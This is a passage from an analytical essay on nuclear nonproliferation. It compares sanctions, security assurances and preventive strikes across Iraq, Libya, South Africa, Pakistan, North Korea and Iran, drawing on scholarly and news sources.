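The chief UN weapons inspector, Demetrius Perricos, objected to the suggestion that Saddam would have been unconstrained once sanctions ended. Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* quotes him as saying that Security Council resolutions ruled this out because they provided for continued monitoring. This weakens the argument that lifting sanctions would have let Iraq rearm, though Saddam might have expelled the inspectors again.

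Duelfer also thought Saddam wanted the world to believe he had more weapons than he did, according to PBS (2004). Pauly finds no new evidence of such a bluff in the Iraqi records he used, many of them recordings of private meetings. He thinks Iraq hid its past mainly because it expected further punishment for admitting it.

### Did containment work in Iraq?

Lopez and Cortright argue that sanctions contained Iraq even though Saddam never fully cooperated. The sanctions denied him most of Iraq's oil money, and military spending fell from more than $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships over ten years. In 1995 American officials, acting on an Israeli tip, intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan on their way to Iraq.

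The same sanctions contributed to a severe humanitarian crisis. In 1996 Iraq began to sell oil under UN supervision to pay for food and other civilian goods, and Saddam's government took a share. Lopez and Cortright cite an estimate that it earned $10.1 billion illegally between 1997 and 2002, about 15% of the revenue from the supervised sales. They consider this far too little to rebuild the army. *Regime Strategic Intent*, however, judges that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

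Lopez and Cortright reply that the narrower sanctions the Security Council approved in May 2002 had restored international support. They had been less enthusiastic about sanctions before the war, when Cortright and Lopez (1999) argued in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* that sanctions had achieved their aims and now did far more harm than good. They believed in both 1999 and 2004 that Iraq had largely disarmed, but only the later article argues for keeping an arms embargo.

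The Duelfer report's findings strongly support the claim that containment had worked up to 2003, but they cannot show how much longer it would have lasted. Containment also left the United States badly informed. The country lost its best source of information when the inspectors left in 1998, and officials then assumed the worst.

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, but it had no nuclear programme left to give up. In February 2003, Iraqi officials told the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency that nothing they did would prevent the war. In March, by Pauly's account, President Bush said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

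### Libya and the intercepted ship

Muammar Gaddafi began seeking a nuclear bomb in 1970, at first for prestige and to match Israel. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, he also wanted to deter the United States. His programme had plenty of money but few experts. Equipment for converting uranium arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and Libya did not put it together until 1998.

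In December 1988 Libyan agents blew up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not surrender two suspects. Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear programme before then, but the United States showed little interest, and the victims' families opposed any dialogue. Libyan officials concluded that Washington wanted to overthrow Gaddafi whatever they did. Libya revived the programme in 1995.

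In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the two disputes by offering to end the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the suspects, while the American sanctions would remain until it dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya could therefore win relief by meeting one demand at a time, which South Africa had never had the chance to do. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Secret talks between Libya, the United States and Britain began in May.

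Gaddafi kept open the options of continuing the nuclear programme and giving it up. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid between $100 million and $200 million for a uranium enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who ran a black market in nuclear technology. In March 2003 Gaddafi's son Seif told British intelligence that Libya wanted to clear the air about its weapons, but Libyan negotiators kept denying for months that it had a nuclear weapons programme.

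In October 2003 American and British agents used information from inside Khan's network to intercept a ship called the *BBC China* at an Italian port. They removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, then showed the Libyans what they had found without announcing it publicly. Since the Americans and British already knew about the centrifuges, Libya had less to fear from confessing. According to Gaddafi's son Seif, their discretion also reassured his father that the two countries were not looking for an excuse to attack.

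Libya let technical experts in within two weeks. In November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the enrichment plant with the head of their nuclear programme. In early December the Libyans handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

### Did the invasion of Iraq decide it?

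The order of events does not fit well with Vice President Dick Cheney's argument that the Iraq war persuaded Libya to give up its programme. Cheney noted that Libya made its announcement only five days after American troops captured Saddam. But the secret talks began in 1999, Seif approached the British before the invasion, and Libya revealed the most sensitive parts of its programme before Saddam's capture. The capture made Gaddafi hesitate, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, spent half an hour on the telephone reassuring him.

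The Iraq war may still have helped persuade Gaddafi. Seif made his approach when an invasion was clearly coming, and that March Gaddafi told a French newspaper that Libya might be a target too. Yet Libya kept importing centrifuge parts for months after Baghdad fell, so fear alone did not persuade him to stop.

In their 2005 article *Who "Won" Libya?*, Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock give most of the credit for Libya's decision to give up its programmes to coercive diplomacy, which combines threats with negotiation and rewards. They divide American policy into three phases. Reagan's air strikes and unilateral sanctions largely failed, the international sanctions of 1989 to 1998 had mixed results, and the secret negotiations succeeded. They attribute the success to limited demands, rewards that matched Libya's concessions, and credible threats. They also point to Libya's weak economy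 and to members of its elite who wanted better relations with the West.

Pauly's evidence fits their account better than Cheney's. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and only the United States could lift the sanctions that mattered most to its recovery. The slow progress of the nuclear programme may also have made it easier to give up, though Pauly doubts this because Libyan leaders believed they were only a few years from a bomb. Still, historians cannot say how much longer the talks would have taken without the invasion of Iraq.

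### The overthrow of Gaddafi

The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Libya in 2006. Britain promised not to attack Libya in a joint letter signed that June, but the United States gave no formal written promise. In March 2011, while Gaddafi was using force against an uprising, the United States, Britain and other countries began air strikes. The rebels overthrew him and killed him in October.

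According to Pauly, President Obama's advisers hardly discussed the 2003 bargain when they debated whether to intervene in Libya. They mainly wanted to prevent a massacre. A few younger staff members warned that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons to avoid an American attack.

Defenders of the intervention can reasonably say that a weapons deal did not entitle Gaddafi to kill his own people. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will care more about whether he would be safe than about why someone might attack him. He should also consider that Gaddafi might not have had a working bomb by 2011 even if he had kept the programme.

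North Korean officials have said explicitly what they learned from Libya. In May 2018 John Bolton, then US national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, collects the responses. State media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya to "disarm itself and then swallowed it up by force". A vice foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, said her country had sacrificed a great deal to become strong so that it would not end up like Libya. The ruling party's newspaper told domestic readers that compromise with imperialists was "essentially a death sentence".

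These statements also justified a policy North Korea already had. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so Gaddafi's fall cannot explain why it built one, though it may help explain why it refuses to disarm. Gaddafi's fate made American assurances harder to believe, but it did not rule out every agreement. Iran's supreme leader also complained that the United States went back on its commitments, yet Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

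### Comparing the three cases

| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Sanctions, but little military threat | Sanctions, inspections and force | Sanctions and a threat of force |
| Unity of the coercing powers | Strong in 1977, but Congress and Reagan later disagreed | The Security Council split over relief | The United States and Britain worked closely together |
| Credibility of assurances | Low until apartheid was ending | Some in 1991, almost none by 1998 | Low at first, much higher by late 2003 |
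| What followed disarmament | Sanctions relief | Continued sanctions, then invasion | Relief, then overthrow eight years later |

More pressure did not reliably bring more cooperation. Iraq faced by far the most pressure. It gave up its weapons in 1991, while it still hoped for sanctions relief, but stopped cooperating in 1998 after losing that hope.

The coercing powers also have to agree on when to end the pressure. Russia and France were willing to reward Iraq for partial compliance, but the United States could block any relief. In the Libyan talks, the two governments that mattered most agreed on the terms and hid them from possible opponents, including Israel and Bolton.

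Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2021) say in *Getting the Balance Right* that international sanctions, combined with diplomacy and incentives, helped to advance security goals in all three countries. This describes Libya well but fits the others less well, because South Africa's rulers changed course largely for domestic reasons and Washington withheld the main incentive from Iraq.

The clearest evidence for Pauly's emphasis on assurances comes from comparing one country's decisions at different times. In 2002 Libya was still importing uranium compounds and testing centrifuges. By the end of 2003 it had agreed to give up its programme, under the same ruler and much the same sanctions, after the Americans and British did more to reassure it. But the threat of force had also grown by then. Pauly also concedes that his theory cannot explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had almost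 no assurance of avoiding war.

Libya is therefore the only one of the three where outside powers made their assurances more credible and a running nuclear programme then ended. Basing a general rule on one case would be risky. Because all three programmes ended, they also cannot show how often similar offers fail. A proper test would have to include governments that received credible assurances and built the bomb anyway.

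## Why did sanctions not stop Pakistan and North Korea?

Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite years of American sanctions. Pakistan was usually a partner of the United States, and Washington twice relaxed its sanctions because it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. North Korea was an enemy with almost no American trade to lose, and China, its main trading partner, did not want the North Korean government to fall.

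### Pakistan and the wars in Afghanistan

Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, just after losing a war to India in which its eastern half became Bangladesh. It had been an American partner since the 1950s, but the Congressional Research Service (2001) describes the partnership as based on different worries, with the United States concerned about Soviet expansion and Pakistan afraid of India.

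Pakistan's nuclear programme relied on stolen technology. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who later supplied Libya, worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped develop centrifuges, and he took designs home at the end of 1975. The United States had been working with the Dutch, British and West German governments since 1960 to keep this technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*).

The United States suspended aid in 1977 because Pakistan planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and resumed it after France backed out in 1978. After American officials learned about Khan's uranium enrichment project, President Carter cut off aid again in April 1979, under the Symington Amendment. His officials had already agreed that ending aid would not help to stop the programme and would complicate the American position in the Persian Gulf, according to a memorandum published by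 the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

Carter also got little help from his allies. In November 1979 his envoy Gerard Smith asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials to take a tougher line on Pakistan and found "little enthusiasm", according to DNA India. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show that Pakistani officials insisted on their country's "unfettered right" to do as it wished.

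In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Pakistan's neighbour. By 8 January 1980 President Carter's national security adviser was completing plans for an aid package for Pakistan, which required a way around the Symington Amendment, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Congress later let President Reagan waive the amendment for Pakistan, and the United States promised $3.2 billion in aid over six years. Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* reports that Washington hoped closer security ties would persuade Pakistan to do without the bomb, and that the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, had urged the Americans to tolerate the nuclear programme and increase their aid.

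As Coe argued, Pakistan expected to get such benefits anyway. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials thought Washington was already "reconciled" to their having the bomb.

American law now gave officials a reason to keep quiet about what they knew. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about his agents' attempts to buy nuclear equipment. The visit was secret because publicity could have endangered American aid to Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment allowed aid only if the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In practice, aid could continue as long as Pakistan stopped just short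 of a finished bomb.

The argument inside the American government over aid to Pakistan intensified in 1987, after customs agents caught a man trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's enrichment programme. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, wanted to cut off aid because Pakistan had already crossed an American "red line" on enrichment and the president's credibility was suffering. Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying anyway, according to summaries in the Digital Archive, an online collection of Cold War documents. In January 1988 Reagan signed waivers that let aid continue. The White House (1988) said that a cut-off would harm American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to stop the programme.

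The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October, President Bush still certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device, but a year later he could not, and the United States stopped aid and arms sales. Pakistan didn't get 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered, as Senator Larry Pressler recounted in the Congressional Record (1995).

A more urgent goal can delay pressure until it is too late to work, as an invented example shows. Suppose the United States values stopping Pakistan's bomb at 6 points and Pakistan's help in Afghanistan at 10, and cutting off aid has a 50% chance of stopping the bomb. A cut-off would gain 3 points on average and lose 10, so the United States should keep sending aid. Once the Soviet Union leaves Afghanistan, Pakistan's help may be worth only 2 points, and a cut-off would be worthwhile if it still had a 50% chance of working. But Pakistan has finished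 most of the work on its bomb by then. If the chance has fallen to 10%, a cut-off gains only 0.6 points, less than the 2 it loses, and the best reason left for it is to show other countries that the United States carries out its threats.

India began a series of nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. President Clinton had offered Pakistan aid and the undelivered aircraft if it did not test. He imposed broad sanctions on both countries, but by December he had waived some of them with permission from Congress. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after al-Qaida's attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions. The United States again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

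The dates strongly support the view that a coercing power relents when it has a more urgent goal. The 1989 certification is weaker evidence, because Soviet troops had already left Afghanistan, although Washington was still arming Afghan rebels. This view explains why the United States relented, but not why Pakistan kept going under pressure in 1979 and throughout the 1990s. Pakistan feared a nuclear-armed India more than the loss of American aid, so steadier pressure might have failed too.

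### Chinese help and the Khan network

Pakistan had another supplier. Khan said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s, though China has never confirmed this. The warhead designs that Libya surrendered in 2003 support part of his account, because they came from his network and described a Chinese bomb. China had a reason to help Pakistan because both countries were rivals of India, and American sanctions on Pakistan did not change that.

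In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for centrifuges. In 1996 the Clinton administration decided not to punish China and settled for a promise that China would not help nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. Here too the United States had larger interests at stake, this time its relationship with China.

Khan had built a network of agents and companies to buy parts for Pakistan, and he later used it to sell nuclear weapons technology. The National Security Archive lists Libya, Iran and North Korea among the recipients. The deals with Iran began in 1987 and those with Libya about ten years later. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president from 2001 to 2008, wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

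After the interception of the *BBC China* exposed the network, Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's permission. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and never let American investigators question him, so it is still unclear how much Pakistan's generals knew. Washington, which needed Musharraf's help against al-Qaida, accepted his handling of the case and made Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" that year. By tolerating Pakistan's programme in the 1980s, Washington had contributed to problems well beyond Pakistan, because the programme went on to supply others.

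### How the North Korean freeze collapsed

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Clinton administration threatened to seek UN sanctions. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and his visit led to the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors return. In return, the United States and its allies promised it two reactors, regular deliveries of fuel oil and the first steps towards diplomatic relations.

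Both sides fell short of their commitments. According to Millar and colleagues, North Korea kept its promise on plutonium but secretly worked on enriching uranium, while the United States delivered fuel oil late and made little progress on diplomatic relations. The reactors were years behind schedule. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly 2025) notes that some scholars blame this delay for the agreement's collapse, but adds that North Korea was cheating anyway. After the United States confronted North Korea about the uranium in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

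Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, compared North Korea with South Korea and Libya and found that rewards had produced concessions in all three. He found that threats and sanctions had worked only on South Korea, an ally, and had provoked the two adversaries into escalating. The Agreed Framework does not clearly show that rewards persuaded North Korea, because the United States was also threatening sanctions and considering an attack when it offered them. The freeze lasted eight years and then failed, so whether the rewards succeeded also depends on how long a concession must last to count as a success.

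In September 2005, during talks that included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, the United States stated that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. That same month, the US Treasury moved against a bank in Macau, which then froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea boycotted the talks over the freeze and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Because the financial pressure coincided with the assurance, the test is not clear evidence that assurances don't matter. After the United States arranged the return of the money in 2007, North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor for a time. The talks failed over how to verify North Korea's promises, and it expelled the inspectors again in 2009.

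### Maximum pressure and the Hanoi summit

The Security Council's first sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test mostly targeted weapons, related technology and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017, after three more nuclear tests and the first flights of intercontinental missiles, the Council also banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped the country's refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year, and told all countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. By South Korean estimates, the North's recorded exports fell more than 90%, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $0.24 billion in 2018.

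Millar and colleagues write that North Korea's economy still grew modestly, but the World Bank data they cite are for South Korea. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018.

When Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for relief from the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump also wanted him to give up sites elsewhere, and they left without a deal. Kim's request for relief is the best evidence that the sanctions hurt his government. But he offered to give up only part of his capacity to make new weapons, and he would have kept the weapons he already had.

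### Why North Korea could bear the pressure

China accounts for more than 80% of North Korea's foreign trade, so sanctions can do only as much harm as China allows. If the North Korean government fell, China could face large numbers of refugees, nuclear weapons in unknown hands, and a united Korea on its border allied with the United States. China therefore has reason to support pressure that hurts the government but doesn't bring it down. In 2017 it voted for new UN sanctions that still allowed it to supply North Korea with crude oil.

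North Korea's rulers can also pass most of the harm from sanctions on to other people. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimated in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the famine of the 1990s killed between 600,000 and one million people, up to 5% of the population. They found that when foreign food aid arrived, the government bought less food abroad, freeing money for other things. Sanctions did not cause the famine, but the government's survival shows how much suffering it could impose without losing power.

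The leadership bears only part of the harm from sanctions, and China limits that harm. Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose the bomb is worth 4 points to the leadership, which bears a fifth of any harm sanctions do to the country. Sanctions would have to do more than 20 points of harm to change the leadership's mind. If China limits the harm to 15 points because it fears that more would cause a collapse, the leadership loses at most 3 points and keeps the bomb.

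Military force was hard to use in place of sanctions because North Korea could retaliate against Seoul. The city lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and about half of South Korea's people live in and around it. North Korea could threaten them long before it had a nuclear weapon. That threat gave it time that most governments building a bomb do not have, and it mainly had to withstand sanctions while it finished the work.

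### Evasion and the end of the UN panel

North Korea has replaced much of its lost income. The estimates below vary in quality, since most depend on intelligence or satellite images:

| Source of income or supplies | Estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coal exports | 1.5 million tons in 2025 | About 22 million tons sold to China in 2016 |
| Oil from Russia | More than 1 million barrels, March to November 2024 | Legal limit of 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year from all countries |
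| Workers abroad | $450 million to $800 million in 2025 | Banned since the end of 2019 |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | About $2.8 billion, January 2024 to September 2025 | $2.8 billion of recorded exports in 2016 |
| Weapons for Russia | Up to 9 million shells and rockets and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 | Banned since 2006 or 2009, depending on the type |

The coal figure comes from South Korean intelligence. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a Seoul human rights group calls it a "bare minimum", since that much coal would fill fewer than 40 large ships. The group counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, though not all carried coal. Companies linked to the defence ministry run almost all the trade, and prisoners and unpaid soldiers dig much of the coal. The Open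 Source Centre, a British research group, made the oil estimate from satellite images of tankers.

If the estimates are right, cyber theft has probably done more than coal smuggling to make up for North Korea's lost exports. The thefts totaled about $1.6 billion a year, more than half of what the country earned from legal exports in 2016. Cyber theft also doesn't require ships, ports, or foreign buyers willing to defy the Security Council. Hackers lose part of what they steal when they convert it into money they can spend, so the country gains less than the total stolen.

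Russia voted for the sanctions of 2016 and 2017, but after invading Ukraine it became one of North Korea's biggest customers. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated violations since 2009, while China abstained. The sanctions remain in force because lifting them would need a new resolution. The Security Council committee that oversees them is still active, and amended an entry on its sanctions list in November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

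In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and several in Europe, set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The MSMT published the table's estimates for workers, stolen cryptocurrency and weapons. Its *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the number of North Korean workers abroad at between 35,600 and 101,280, most of them in China. The North Korean government takes 80% to 90% of their wages. Some of the workers build military drones in Russia, where officials have disguised workers as students.

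The new team can use intelligence from its member countries, and Russia cannot veto its reports. But it doesn't speak for the UN, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it, so both can dismiss its findings as their rivals' claims. The range for workers abroad is so wide partly because the countries that employ most of them do not cooperate.

### North Korea's arsenal in late 2026

SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has possibly assembled around 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more. In August, President Trump put the total at 57 and said he would meet Kim later in the year. Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister then gave parliament a figure of 80 to 120, which he later said came from a private research institute.

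North Korea's nuclear arsenal will probably keep growing. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a new extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon looked complete from the outside, only weeks after construction began. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) notes that the agency has to rely on satellite images and open sources.

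Pauly argues that the United States and South Korea should stop demanding disarmament for now, because the demand makes it harder for North Korea to believe that it will be safe if it does not attack. He supports South Korea's proposal to seek a freeze instead. A freeze would require less of North Korea, but it would also let a state that broke the rules keep its weapons, and other governments might conclude that they could do the same. Pauly accepts that the idea is controversial among American allies.

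### Stopping, slowing, raising the price and limiting exports

Sanctions stopped neither programme, but governments also use them to slow a programme, make it more expensive or keep its products from spreading.

Measures other than sanctions caused the clearest delays. After France cancelled the sale of a plutonium plant, Pakistan had no reactor that could make plutonium for weapons until 1998, twenty years later. By then it had made its first bombs with uranium, so the cancellation delayed the plutonium route more than it delayed the bomb. In North Korea, the Agreed Framework halted work on two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. North Korea never finished them. The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 have had no such clear effect. Millar and colleagues estimated that North Korea had nearly three dozen weapons in mid-2019, and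 the arsenal has grown by more than half since then. It might have grown faster without sanctions, but nobody can measure that.

The evidence that sanctions hurt both countries is much stronger. Pakistan went without its aircraft for years, and North Korea lost most of its legal exports and asked for sanctions relief at the Hanoi summit. But much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the decision to build a bomb. Sanctions have also hurt North Korea less since Russia started buying from it. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy grew by 3.7% in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years.

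Sanctions on the two governments have a poor record of limiting exports. Khan's sales to Libya began and grew in the 1990s, when Pakistan was under its longest American cut-off. The sales ended because of intelligence work, not sanctions. UN sanctions imposed in 2006 did not stop North Korea from helping Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The arms embargo did make it harder for North Korea to find customers for its missiles, since most buyers had reason to fear American or UN penalties. Russia had much less to fear as a buyer because it was already under heavy Western sanctions and could veto new UN ones.

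## What does force add when sanctions fail, and what does Iran show?

When sanctions fail, a state can still try to destroy a rival's weapons programme before it produces a bomb. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, and reserve "pre-emptive" for an attack meant to stop an imminent strike. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The attacks wrecked Iran's main enrichment plants, but inspectors have since lost track of its most dangerous uranium.

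### Why a state attacks a rival that is still weak

War destroys things that two states could have shared, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. But a state that is about to become stronger may have no reason to keep the deal later.

In this invented example, two states divide something worth 100 points this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning everything in both years, and the war costs each side 10 points. War is therefore worth 150 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one. Both would do better to split the points 80 to 20 each year, which would give them 160 and 40.

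Suppose the weaker state will have a bomb next year, which will cut the stronger state's chance of winning a war to 30%. War would then be worth only 20 points to the stronger state, so the weaker state will concede no more than that. Even if the weaker state gave up everything this year, the stronger state would get only 120 points over the two years, compared with 150 from attacking now. The weaker state can promise to keep conceding 80, but once it has the bomb, it gains by breaking that promise. A promise not to build the bomb would solve the problem if the stronger state could verify that the promise was being kept.

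*Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, showed how much depends on that check. If a weapons programme is easy to see and a bomb would harm the stronger state more than a war would, the threat of attack should deter the programme without any fighting. If the stronger state sees only hints of a programme, its rival may be tempted to build a bomb in secret, and the stronger state may attack a rival that isn't building one.

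Suppose a rival's bomb would do the stronger state 60 points of harm and a preventive war would do it 15. The stronger state should attack once it puts the chance of a secret programme above 15/60, or 25%. If it attacked every rival at exactly that level of suspicion, three out of four attacks would hit states that had no programme. Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no nuclear programme left.

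A state that suspects a programme can also wait. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a threatened state that watches the programme and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Waiting makes sense if the programme might fail or end for other reasons. Suppose the programme has a 30% chance of ending by itself within a year, and the state will attack next year if the programme has neither ended nor produced a bomb. With the costs above, the state should wait as long as the chance of a bomb within the year is below 10%. But its information about the programme is imperfect, so it may be surprised by a finished bomb or attack a programme that was not close to one.

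Policies meant to prevent either outcome can backfire. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes from this model that sabotage, better intelligence and a stronger ability to attack may discourage one state from seeking a bomb but encourage another. For example, sabotage that slows a programme might also persuade the state watching it to postpone an attack, which makes it safer to continue the programme.

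### What strikes have achieved

Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes more often than they have done so. President Kennedy looked at ways to stop China's bomb, including sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African nuclear plant, and in the 1980s India planned a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found that states are more likely to attack when they expect the other state to use a bomb or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

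Some leaders have taken those consequences seriously. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, recounts that India called off its raid partly because it feared condemnation. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria, and he refused because he expected "severe blowback". Israel, which had fought several wars with Syria, then bombed the reactor itself. This fits the broader finding, since the state with more to fear was willing to accept the consequences.

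There were 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

| Attack | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway, 1942–44 | The first failed, but bombing in 1943 cut production for a few months | Saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany |
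| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Destroyed the reactor | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| United States on Iraqi sites, 1991 | Badly damaged some sites and missed others that it did not know about | UN inspectors uncovered much of the rest |
| Israel on a reactor in Syria, 2007 | Destroyed the reactor before it started working | Syria bulldozed the site |

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, because it believed the reactor served a secret weapons programme. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel also wanted to act before the reactor started up, since bombing a working reactor might have caused a meltdown. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. It was also under international inspection, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had been caught misusing the reactor.

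Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to trace what happened after the raid. The raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower than making plutonium. Ten years later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors did not discover the programme until after the 1991 war. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a preventive attack can increase the danger in the long run.

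Whether such a raid looks successful depends on how long afterwards it is judged. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of building a bomb within five years and will otherwise give up. A raid makes a bomb impossible for five years but provokes a greater effort, which has a 60% chance of succeeding within ten. The raid then lowers the chance of a bomb within five years from 40% to zero, but raises the chance within ten years from 40% to 60%. Defenders of the Osirak raid can fairly reply that Saddam Hussein might have sought a bomb anyway, and that Iraq still had none when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Iraq might well have had one soon afterwards if the invasion had not led to a war and inspections.

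The Syrian raid has a better record. Syria had no similar site to fall back on. No evidence has emerged that it built a replacement, but civil war broke out there in 2011, so the raid may not fully explain this. Few governments condemned the raid.

Osirak and the Syrian reactor were each the main bottleneck in a young nuclear programme. Iran already had several important sites when Fuhrmann wrote, and he thought an attack there was much less likely to succeed. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike may temporarily halt a programme but can drive an advanced one underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

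Strikes delay a programme most when it is young and concentrated in one place. But Bas and Coe expect a state to wait until the programme is advanced before attacking, when the programme's scientists know more and its equipment may be in several places. An early strike is also the hardest to justify under international law, because the danger is still remote.

### Iran before the strikes

The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967, according to The Journal's *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026). The two countries became enemies after Iran's 1979 revolution. In 2002, Iranian exiles revealed a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz.

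About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment removes the other atoms, and most of the work comes early. Ignoring losses, this is what is left of 1,000 atoms at each level:

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left | Significance for Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1,000 | Natural uranium |
| 3.67% | 191 | Limit in the 2015 agreement |
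| 20% | 35 | Level Iran first reached in 2010 |
| 60% | 12 | Level Iran first reached in 2021 |
| 90% | 8 | Usual level for a bomb |

Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. After it ignored a demand to stop enriching, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them three times by 2010. Russia and China voted in favour each time. Oil sanctions put the most pressure on Iran. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalised foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. As the sanctions tightened, Iran went from 164 centrifuges at Natanz in early 2006 to about 19,000 in all by 2013.

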